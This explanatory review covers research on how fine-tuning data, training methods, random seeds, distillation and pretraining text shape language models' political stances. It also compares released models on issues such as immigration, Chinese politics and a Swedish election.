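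Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. They also argue that DPO strengthens a model's existing leaning when the training data agree with it, but only partly overcomes that leaning when the data oppose it. The abortion results don't fit this second claim well, since DPO moved the model about as far in either direction. DPO also used a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of the difference between methods could come from its larger update steps.

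PPO may also change models' positions more than the table suggests. The paper reports that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points in models that had already been trained on Alpaca. But it lists identical shifts for a Llama and a Qwen model on every topic, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

### Mixing the answers of two parties

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways, but Liu and colleagues changed only the balance of opinion, using their eleven mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers. They trained on 100 questions, each in 25 rewordings, and kept another 100 for testing. They ran similar experiments with questions that divide people by education and by religion.

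The study applied five training paths to three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The paths were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order. The last stage used the mixture under test, and any earlier stages used an even mix. With a 60% Democratic mixture, SFT shows the model the Democratic answer in 60% of the examples, DPO marks it as preferred in 60% of the pairs, and GRPO rewards it with a probability of 60% each time a prompt comes up.

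The agreement score measures which party the finished model sides with. If its answer matches the Democratic majority on D questions and the Republican majority on R questions, then

agreement = D / (D + R)

The score ignores answers that match neither party. The amplification score compares agreement with p, the Democratic share of the training answers:

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, or p − agreement if p is below 0.5

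A positive amplification score means that the model is more one-sided than its data. For example, after SFT on a 60% Democratic mixture, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, as it would if it sided with Democrats on 72 questions and Republicans on 28, so its amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With a 40% mixture, 20 percentage points lower, its agreement was 0.26, 46 points lower, and its amplification was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

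This is the average amplification on the party questions, in percentage points, leaving out the mixtures of 0%, 50% and 100%:

| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

A model that took the larger party's side on every question would average 25 points. Across party, education and religion, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and subject showed some amplification.

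Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most likely answer. Like greedy decoding, this turns a 60 to 40 split into 100 to 0. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank for every path, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear.

The order of the stages also mattered. Ending with GRPO gave much less amplification than ending with DPO, even though both orders used the same three methods. The team suggests that DPO narrows the model's output so much that the eight answers it samples for each prompt in GRPO are nearly identical. Those answers would then earn nearly the same reward, leaving GRPO little to reinforce. DPO compares two fixed answers, so it does not depend on varied samples and can still have a strong effect after GRPO.

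### What carries over to other questions and formats

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering still moved toward whichever party supplied more of the answers in their fine-tuning data, but they exaggerated that party's share much less.

The lean also spread to the 100 party questions that were not in the training data. Agreement with the Democratic side on these questions rose with the Democratic share of the training mixture, mainly between 30% and 70%, and then leveled off. It usually changed less than the mixture did, so most models did not amplify the imbalance on these questions. On the questions the models had seen, most of the amplification remained even when the training data included five general-knowledge examples for every opinion example.

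In most cases, listing the options in reverse order also reversed the effect, so a model trained mostly on Democratic answers sided more often with Republicans. This makes the results look weaker as evidence about opinions. Each question had always listed its options in the same order during training, so a model could learn to answer "1" to the immigration question without learning what option 1 said.

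The experiment is therefore better evidence of how training data controls a model's answers to a fixed questionnaire than of how it controls its views. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their models answer freely.

### Chance against data on the same questions

Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with three seeds, so the effect of chance can be compared directly with the effect of the data. For each model and path, they calculated the standard deviation of agreement across seeds and took its root mean square over the eleven mixtures. The result ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, whereas changing the mixture moved agreement across almost the whole scale, from 0.00 to 0.99 for Llama after SFT.

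Comparing mixtures across the full range exaggerates the effect that data would usually have, because few developers would train on one party's answers alone. A small change in the mixture is a fairer comparison. Between the 40% and 60% mixtures, Llama's agreement rose by about 2.3 points for each percentage point of change in the data. Its standard deviation between seeds was 4.2 points, so changing the seed typically had about the same effect as changing the Democratic share of the corpus by 2 percentage points. The Democratic shares of two datasets that developers choose for their coding examples could easily differ by more than that.

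GRPO was the most sensitive two-stage path in Qwen and OLMo, with a spread of 0.064 in both, compared with 0.023 in Qwen and 0.012 in OLMo for DPO. This fits the idea that chance affects the outcome more when a model trains on its own samples, but Llama's spread was nearly the same after GRPO (0.025) and DPO (0.023).

If seeds decide close calls, they should matter most when the data are evenly mixed. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread separately for each mixture, but their averages allow a rough check. The spread in agreement covers all eleven mixtures, while the spread in amplification leaves out 0%, 50% and 100%. For Llama after SFT, GRPO and DPO, the figures are 0.056 and 0.020. The typical spread at the three missing mixtures must then be

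√((11 × 0.056² − 8 × 0.020²) / 3) ≈ 0.10

Most of this probably comes from the 50% mixture, since a 0% or 100% mixture contains only one party's answers. If all of it does, the spread at 50% is about 0.18, nine times the typical spread at the other mixtures.

Most of the other results are less striking. Even if seeds made no difference at 0% and 100%, the spread across seeds at 50% would exceed the average for the intermediate mixtures in only about half of the 15 model-path combinations. These estimates are also very imprecise because they rely on three seeds. The experiment therefore leaves open whether chance matters more near an even mix.

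Averages can also hide changes on individual questions, as they did for test scores. Liu and colleagues published only averages for the seed test, so readers cannot tell how often a new seed reverses a model's answer to a given question.

Models fine-tuned on evenly divided data can still take firm sides on individual questions. The team measured each model's confidence on a scale from 0, for equal probabilities on all options, to 1, for certainty. With the 50% mixture, average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and over 0.9 when GRPO followed. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.25 is a split of roughly 79 to 21, and 0.9 is a split of roughly 99 to 1.

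A leaning in the base model, the seed, or small chance differences in the data could have determined those sides, since the overall balance of opinion could not. In SFT, each question had 25 rewordings, each paired with one party's answer, so no question could have an exact tie, and a majority of 13 to 12 might have been enough to decide the model's position. The seed test kept the training examples fixed, so it could not detect the effect of such differences in the data.

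### Undoing a preference with more training

A developer who discovers an unwanted lean may try to train it away. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama models that already favored one party. The table shows which side a model took after one more stage of training, depending on the Democratic share of the new data. "Balanced" means an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Method of further training | Model first trained on only Republican answers | Model first trained on only Democratic answers |
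|---|---|---|
| SFT | Balanced at 50%, Democratic from 60% | Balanced at 50%, Republican at 40% or less |
| DPO | Balanced at 70%, Democratic from 80% | Republican at 30% or less, otherwise Democratic |
| GRPO | Republican at every mixture, even 100% | Balanced at 20% or less, otherwise Democratic |

SFT on evenly mixed data removed the preference, but DPO on the same data left it nearly intact. GRPO failed to make the Republican model balanced even when it rewarded only Democratic answers, probably because the model never gave any, so there were none to reinforce. This experiment had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the lack of variety in the model's answers was enough to keep the preference in place.

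Paths with both DPO and GRPO preserved old preferences even more strongly. When GRPO came last, four of eleven Llama starting models, five Qwen models and eight OLMo models could not reach balance with any mixture. This path also produced the least amplification, so a method that responds weakly to one-sided data can also be poor at removing a lean.

These are clear cases of path dependence, because two models can finish with the same training data and still take opposite sides. Training history can matter even when models end up on the same side. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all finished with a Democratic lean after two stages. When given an added instruction to ignore the question and choose the Republican option, models that had been balanced after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had sided with Democrats, compared with 14% for models that had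 leaned Democratic from the start.

Models that had started out Republican were also much easier to revert than models that had leaned Democratic throughout, a difference that a questionnaire would not have shown. When the team removed half of the weight changes from the last training stage, the first group reverted on 59% of those questions and the second on only 1%.

### Passing a preference to another model

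Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary tests, covering commonsense language puzzles, academic knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions called for an opinion. The researchers then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers.

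The students of teachers with opposite positions ended up slightly apart on the survey questions. The teachers differed by an average of 63 points of agreement on the questions they had trained on, and their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. The random seed alone could produce a gap that small in any single pair, but the average gap had the expected direction for every student model, test and training path, which chance would not easily produce.

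A developer who trains a model on another model's solutions to arithmetic problems could therefore also give it a slight political lean. The student and teacher models both answered numbered survey questions, so the students may have partly inherited a tendency to choose certain option numbers. That would not explain the whole effect, since the mathematics answers had no options to choose from.

### Why some studies point to pretraining instead

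These results seem to conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who found that the base model explained more of a fine-tuned model's cognitive biases than the fine-tuning data did. But the behaviors are different, because fine-tuning data rarely teaches a cognitive bias directly, while the data in Liu and colleagues' experiment included the test questions and their answers.

The studies also differed in how much they changed the data, which affects how important the data looks relative to the base model. Suppose that changing the base model typically moves a stance by 5 points. If switching datasets moves it by 2 points, the base model will look more important, and if switching moves it by 40 points, the data will. Itzhak and colleagues compared two general-purpose datasets, while Liu and colleagues switched from one party's answers to the other's, which are about as far apart as two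 sets of answers to the same questions can be.

WildChat and Alpaca are closer to what an ordinary developer would choose, and fine-tuning on them still changed models' stances considerably. But they contain plenty of relevant text, and that text favors different positions. If a dataset never mentioned a subject, the model's stance on it would presumably depend more on the base model.

Results on questions outside the training data give some support for this. After training on even mixtures, the three models' agreement scores for direct answers, without reasoning, ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 on questions they had seen and from 0.29 to 0.67 on questions they had not. The wider range on unseen questions may reflect the base models' own leanings, but the question sets are small and the seed test did not cover unseen questions.

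Neither study of opinions can measure how much of the models' positions came from pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues left that stage out of their analysis. Liu and colleagues could not score the base models, because those models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions. A fuller test would fine-tune several base models on each of several ordinary datasets, with several seeds for every pairing, and ask for open-ended answers on immigration. Reward models' inherited preferences for "freedom" and "love" are a further reason not to rule out pretraining, since they persisted through training on tens of thousands of comparisons.

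### Training a model to be neutral

The neutral stances described so far were by-products, such as the refusals that models learned from WildChat, but developers can also train for neutrality on purpose. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) aimed to make a model treat matching requests from the left and right alike. They paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked the model to argue for and against each.

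They scored the answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency is high if the model uses the same tone and framing for both subjects in a pair, and helpfulness consistency is high if it gives direct, substantial answers. It is easy to score high on only one measure, since a model that hedges about everything can keep an even tone, and one that writes any propaganda users request can be helpful to everyone.

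The training method rewarded both political balance and helpfulness. For each topic in the sentiment part, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer in advance. It then placed the trained model's answer between these two on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 received the highest reward. The program multiplied this reward by another for helpfulness, so a balanced refusal received little or no reward. For other prompts, the program rewarded only helpfulness.

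About 1,000 prompts were enough to change Qwen3 14B considerably:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on a separate test | 82% | 98% |

GPT-5.5, not Gemini, scored the two consistency measures, which reduces the risk that Qwen had merely learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. Instructions alone worked less well. When the team gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

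Phan and colleagues also tested whether the model had a political leaning behind its neutral answers by making it choose between policy proposals. Its choices became somewhat more centrist, although the training had not targeted them. The training therefore slightly shifted the model's positions as well as its tone, but those positions stayed in the same general range as before.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

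This method's balance depends on the two answers that mark the ends of the scale. If Gemini wrote a mild left-wing answer and an extreme right-wing one, the midpoint would lie to the right, and the model would learn to treat that position as neutral. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and checked several models before choosing one to write the answers. They also note that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus, and suggest developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly.

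Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by the reactions of people who disagree. They set aside any answer that another answer could beat with one side at no cost to its approval on the other. Of the rest, the neutral answer is the one that the two sides approve of most equally. Here are some imaginary approval rates for answers about immigration:

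| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for immigration | 80% | 30% |
| Gives one paragraph to each side | 70% | 68% |
| Declines to answer | 40% | 40% |

Declining divides approval exactly equally, but both groups prefer the answer with two paragraphs, so it is the neutral one.

To test the idea, Stray and colleagues collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people in the United States on 20 divisive issues. The prompts came from real Reddit posts, some of them angry or slanted. Participants rated answers without knowing which model had written them. Answers with a short paragraph for each side most often came closest to this definition of neutrality. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. Participants' approval of them was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side.

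This definition still requires choices. Someone has to decide which issues have two sides worth balancing, and the team deliberately chose policy disputes, such as carbon taxes, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Someone also has to decide whose approval counts. The study surveyed only Americans, and an answer that satisfies both sides in the United States might satisfy only one in another country. Stray and colleagues note that a developer could give a larger group more weight instead of aiming for equal approval.

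The definitions can also conflict. An assistant that sides firmly with Democrats on half of all issues and with Republicans on the other half gets a perfectly balanced agreement score, but both parties might dislike many of its answers. An assistant that argues equally well for and against immigration on request can score high on helpfulness consistency, but VAL-Bench would count it as inconsistent because it does not keep to one view.

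A developer can also reasonably decide against neutrality. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for building AI for advocacy and ask only that some widely used models keep the trust of people on both sides.

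## Comparing released models with one another and with their training data

Outside researchers can't retrain Claude or GPT with a new random seed, but they can compare released models. If chance alone determined stances, models built independently by different companies should disagree, with some favoring immigration and others opposing it. If each of nine models had an even chance of taking either side of a question, all nine would agree on only about one question in 256.

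Frequent agreement therefore suggests a common cause. The models may have learned from overlapping text, their developers may have used similar methods, or one model may have trained on another's answers. Disagreement is harder to interpret because two companies' models differ in their training text, size, design and fine-tuning as well as their random seeds.

### How far released models agree

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them disputes in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They asked each question in three wordings and took each model's majority answer. They report in the introduction that all nine models leaned the same way on 8 issues, but their detailed results list 11. For example, every model sided with Greece in the Aegean Islands dispute and called the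 2017 blockade of Qatar unjustified. If the models had chosen sides at random, even one unanimous answer would have been unlikely. Some of the 11 questions are hardly unsettled, though, such as whether women should have the same rights as men.

These results rule out pure chance, but chance could still have played a smaller role. Of the 216 answers, 22 (about 10%) differed from the majority. If each model independently had a 10% chance of dissenting on every question, all nine models would still agree on about 9 of the 24 questions.

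Which models gave the minority answers, and on which subjects, is more informative than the total. A small Mistral model gave seven of the 22 minority answers, and DeepSeek gave six. Five of DeepSeek's six supported the Chinese government, which suggests a cause specific to that subject. Four of the Mistral model's seven changed with the wording, so they may not be stances. The nine models are also not independent of one another, because four came from OpenAI, and two of those, GPT-4o and GPT-5, gave the same answer on every issue.

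*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested what models write when a user asks for help with a text. Its 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", come from real conversations with chatbots. Eight models from four families wrote about each issue using 1,000 of the templates. On 74% to 85% of the issues, depending on the model, at least half of a model's texts fell into the same stance category, which could be neutral.

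The team compared pairs of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two models divide their texts among the categories in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no category in common. The two least similar models had an average divergence of only 0.02 across all the issues.

However, the scale makes differences look small. If one model supports a policy in 60% of its texts and another in 43%, and both oppose it in the rest, the divergence is also about 0.02. Two models can therefore score as very similar and still favor opposite sides of a closely balanced issue.

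Röttger and colleagues had data on American voters for 20 issues, and on 17 of them the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The researchers could not determine the cause. One possible cause is training for truthfulness, which Fulay and colleagues linked to a left-leaning preference. Another is training to encourage fairness and kindness.

### Size and political leaning

If a model's politics were due to chance, there would also be no reason to expect its size to predict them. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that shows voters which parties they agree with. They used each model's agreement with five parties to fill an imaginary parliament, then measured how far the average seat was from the center. A score of 0% is the center and 100% is the far left of the chamber.

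All seven models leaned left. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged 9%, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the largest averaged 22%. Ranking the models by lean also ranked them by size, which a random ordering would do one time in 210. The team also looked at release date, language and country of origin, so the chance of finding some pattern by luck was higher than that.

Four of the seven models were versions of Meta's Llama, and all seven are old by current standards. The scale also follows the seating order of the German parliament, which puts the Greens in the middle, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as centrist. Exler and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible but did not test this. Larger models may learn the balance of opinion in their training text more accurately, which would fit Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger models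 with different seeds grow more alike.

### Six models and a Swedish election

More recent models differ more visibly. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues asked six models to write Swedish texts about 107 policy proposals, using 77 templates from IssueBench (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). The table shows how many proposals each model treated neutrally or supportively in at least half of its texts, and the average correlation between its positions and those of the other five models.

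| Model | Neutral | Supportive | Average correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 7 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

"Supportive" here means agreeing with the proposal as written, whether it came from the left or the right. No model mostly opposed any proposal. The prompts may explain part of this, since one supposedly neutral request was for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the existing Gender Recognition Act. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model argues for whatever proposal it is given.

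GPT's neutrality may likewise be a general habit, like the one that models learned from WildChat, instead of 77 separate judgments.

Grok differed in its politics as well as its style. On a scale from −2 (full opposition) to +2 (full support), it scored −0.46 on a third legal gender, while the other models averaged +0.83. It scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive of banning burqas in public and of life sentences for teenagers.

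These differences all point in a conservative direction, so they probably have a common cause rather than coming from separate accidents on each issue. That cause could be Grok's training text, a deliberate decision by its developer, xAI, or, in principle, a single accident early in training that changed the model's general outlook. Bruinsma and colleagues used another language model to classify the texts and have not finished checking its labels against human ones.

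### Models from China and the West

Country of origin predicts some differences between models, especially on subjects about China. In IssueBench, Alibaba's Qwen usually wrote positively about China's political system, while the American models tended to be more negative. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had models describe prominent political figures and concluded that the descriptions reflected the worldview of the models' creators (*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, 2024).

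Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated a model's origin from the language of the prompt. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write about 30 issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China, in English and Chinese. These are the shares of texts that were mostly or entirely critical:

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
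|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 10.5% | 8.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 17.8% | 16.3% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 19.2% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 19.0% | 30.4% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

In English, DeepSeek was about as critical on the China issues as GPT-4o mini. In Chinese, both Chinese models became much less critical on the China issues and more critical on the US issues. Over all 60 issues, stances differed slightly more between languages (an average divergence of 0.066) than between American and Chinese models (0.056).

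A model uses the same weights in both languages, so differences between training runs can't explain the gap between its English and Chinese answers. All four models were also less critical on the China issues when answering in Chinese. A likely reason is that Chinese-language training text is more favorable to China.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested this explanation directly. They found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus, and in 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then gave an open Llama 2 model extra pretraining on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's.

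This experiment tested the effect of changing the data, so it is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models. But the state media documents were concentrated at the end of pretraining, where they may have had more influence than if they had been scattered through a corpus. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that in those with less press freedom, models were more favorable to the government in the local language.

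State media can make up a large part of a model's training data in a less common language. *The World as Viewed by 136Countries* (2026) found that it made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Russian and Ukrainian state media took opposing stances on Crimea. A developer who adds text in a language only to improve a model's fluency could therefore unintentionally teach it a government's position.

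### When models agree on the facts and read the question differently

In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) used nine models from eight laboratories to place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. The models usually agreed, with a Krippendorff's α (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.86.

The widest split concerned Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian armed group that overthrew the Ba'athist government and now rules the country. Nine models scored the group from −10 (against the regime) to +10 (for it). Three answered −10, two answered −9, and the other four gave scores between +7 and +8. The average of about −2 suggests mild opposition, which none of the models expressed.

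Models at both ends of the scale cited the same facts, that the group had toppled the old government and now governed Syria, but they disagreed about which government was "the regime". The five low scores measured the group's attitude to the government it had overthrown, and the four high scores measured its attitude to the government it was now running. American and Chinese models appeared on both sides, so country of origin does not explain the split. The models might have agreed if Gara had asked about each government separately.

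Other parties in countries with rival political orders produced similar splits. Gara had three language models classify the causes of the 22 widest disagreements on this scale. The models attributed 64% to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion over definitions. These shares are approximate because any two models agreed only 76% of the time.

Chance could still decide which reading a model adopts. If both readings of "the regime" fit its training about equally well, retraining with a new random seed might move its score from −10 to +8 without changing what it has learned about Syria or how it judges the group. A study that retrains models and counts reversed answers should therefore check whether the models understood the question in the same way. Answers on which models agree need checking too, because models that learned from overlapping text can share a mistake.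 In an early trial, giving one model source documents changed its scores more than switching to another model did.

### Disputed facts and philosophy

The models that Alali and colleagues tested disagreed most about whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. People who agree about what happened can still disagree about how much corruption, unemployment or the wish for elections mattered. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answered yes, while GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Mistral and Llama answered no. OpenAI's models were on both sides, so models from the same developer did not always agree.

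However, every model except Grok changed its answer at least once when Alali and colleagues added arguments, reversed the question or changed the language. GPT-5, for example, switched to "no" after a brief counterargument. The five-to-four split is therefore weak evidence of lasting differences between the models.

On moral questions, models seem to agree more about the arguments than about the verdict. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' reasoning was broadly similar, though their answers were not identical. They readily recognized classic cases, such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. They then set out the familiar positions before choosing. This pattern could arise if the models all learn the same unsettled debate from their training text, and later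 training or chance determines their answers.

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) studied scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it is. They had a language model impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers who had answered a survey of 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist". The imitations' average views differed from the respondents' by only a few percent, but were slightly less realist and more coherent.

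Their experiment tested how well a model plays a role, so it does not show what the model would say by default or whether other models would give the same answer. It does suggest that a model can reproduce a range of expert opinion when told whom to imitate. If the same model always gives one answer when no one assigns it a role, that is probably not because it failed to learn the alternatives.

### Matching stances to training text

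Comparing a model's stances with the text it learned from gives the best case against chance, but it requires open training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, chose three model families whose pretraining corpora do not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They sampled documents from each corpus and from Olmo's fine-tuning data, and had a language model label each document's stance on eight policies. The stance of a corpus on a policy is

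stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the sample from the Pile, Pythia's training data, 459 documents supported a restrictive migration policy and 533 opposed one. This gives a stance of −74/992, or about −0.07, a slight lean against restriction.

The team measured the models' stances on the same scale using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They asked about each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers each time. The correlation between a model's eight stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset.

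Olmo's stances on these broad policies followed the balance of opinion in its training data, which we would have no reason to expect if seeds decided those stances. The correlation was already 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining corpus, so it did not depend on fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, the correlation between the model and its fine-tuning data was 0.96. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to 1, and the models also leaned left on most of the policies.

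### What eight policies cannot show

Five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, so the average correlation of 0.88 depends heavily on one family. With only eight policies, the individual correlations are also imprecise. Falcon's was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be zero. Pythia gave many invalid answers, which made its stances harder to measure.

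A more basic difficulty is that four of the policies are left-wing as worded and four are right-wing. Here are the stances in RefinedWeb, Falcon's corpus, next to those of an imaginary model that leans left by the same amount on everything:

| Policy | RefinedWeb | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Liberal society | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.36 | 0.5 |
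| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.5 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.5 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −0.5 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.49 | −0.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon's 0.88. A model could therefore match its corpus this well just by leaning left, without learning how strongly the corpus favors each policy. The result is good evidence that the models and the text lean in the same general direction, but weak evidence that the text determined any particular stance.

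The corpora are also too similar to show whether each model follows its own training data. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Given that figure and Falcon's correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, Falcon's correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon never trained on the Pile. A better test would use corpora whose stances differ and check whether the models trained on them differ in the same way.

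Immigration is a partial exception to the overall match. Every corpus leaned against restrictive migration policy, but Pythia slightly favored it. This could be an effect of the seed or noise from a model that often failed to answer properly.

Each of the eight scores also averages answers to many statements, so it can hide individual answers that would reverse with a new seed. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as a correlation and do not claim that changing the data would change the models proportionally.

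### One training run per model

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the random seed, because they include only one finished training run for each recipe. Adding models from more companies would not help, since their data and methods would differ as well as their seeds. Researchers need at least two runs with the same recipe to see how much the results can differ by chance alone.

Differences between released models can still suggest an upper limit on the seed's effect. If the seed and the other causes of those differences act independently, their variances add, so the seed's share can't exceed the total. In the Swedish study, Claude's positions differed from those of the other models by an average of 0.24 on a scale four points wide. Under the independence assumption, a new seed would typically move a model like Claude by no more than about 0.24, although the shift could be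 larger on particular proposals.

This limit may be too low if something reduces the differences that chance produced. Two base models with opposite leanings could both become neutral if their developers train them toward neutrality. Training on answers from another company's model could hide differences that the seeds had produced. Developers also choose which runs to release, so a model with an unusual stance may never reach the public.
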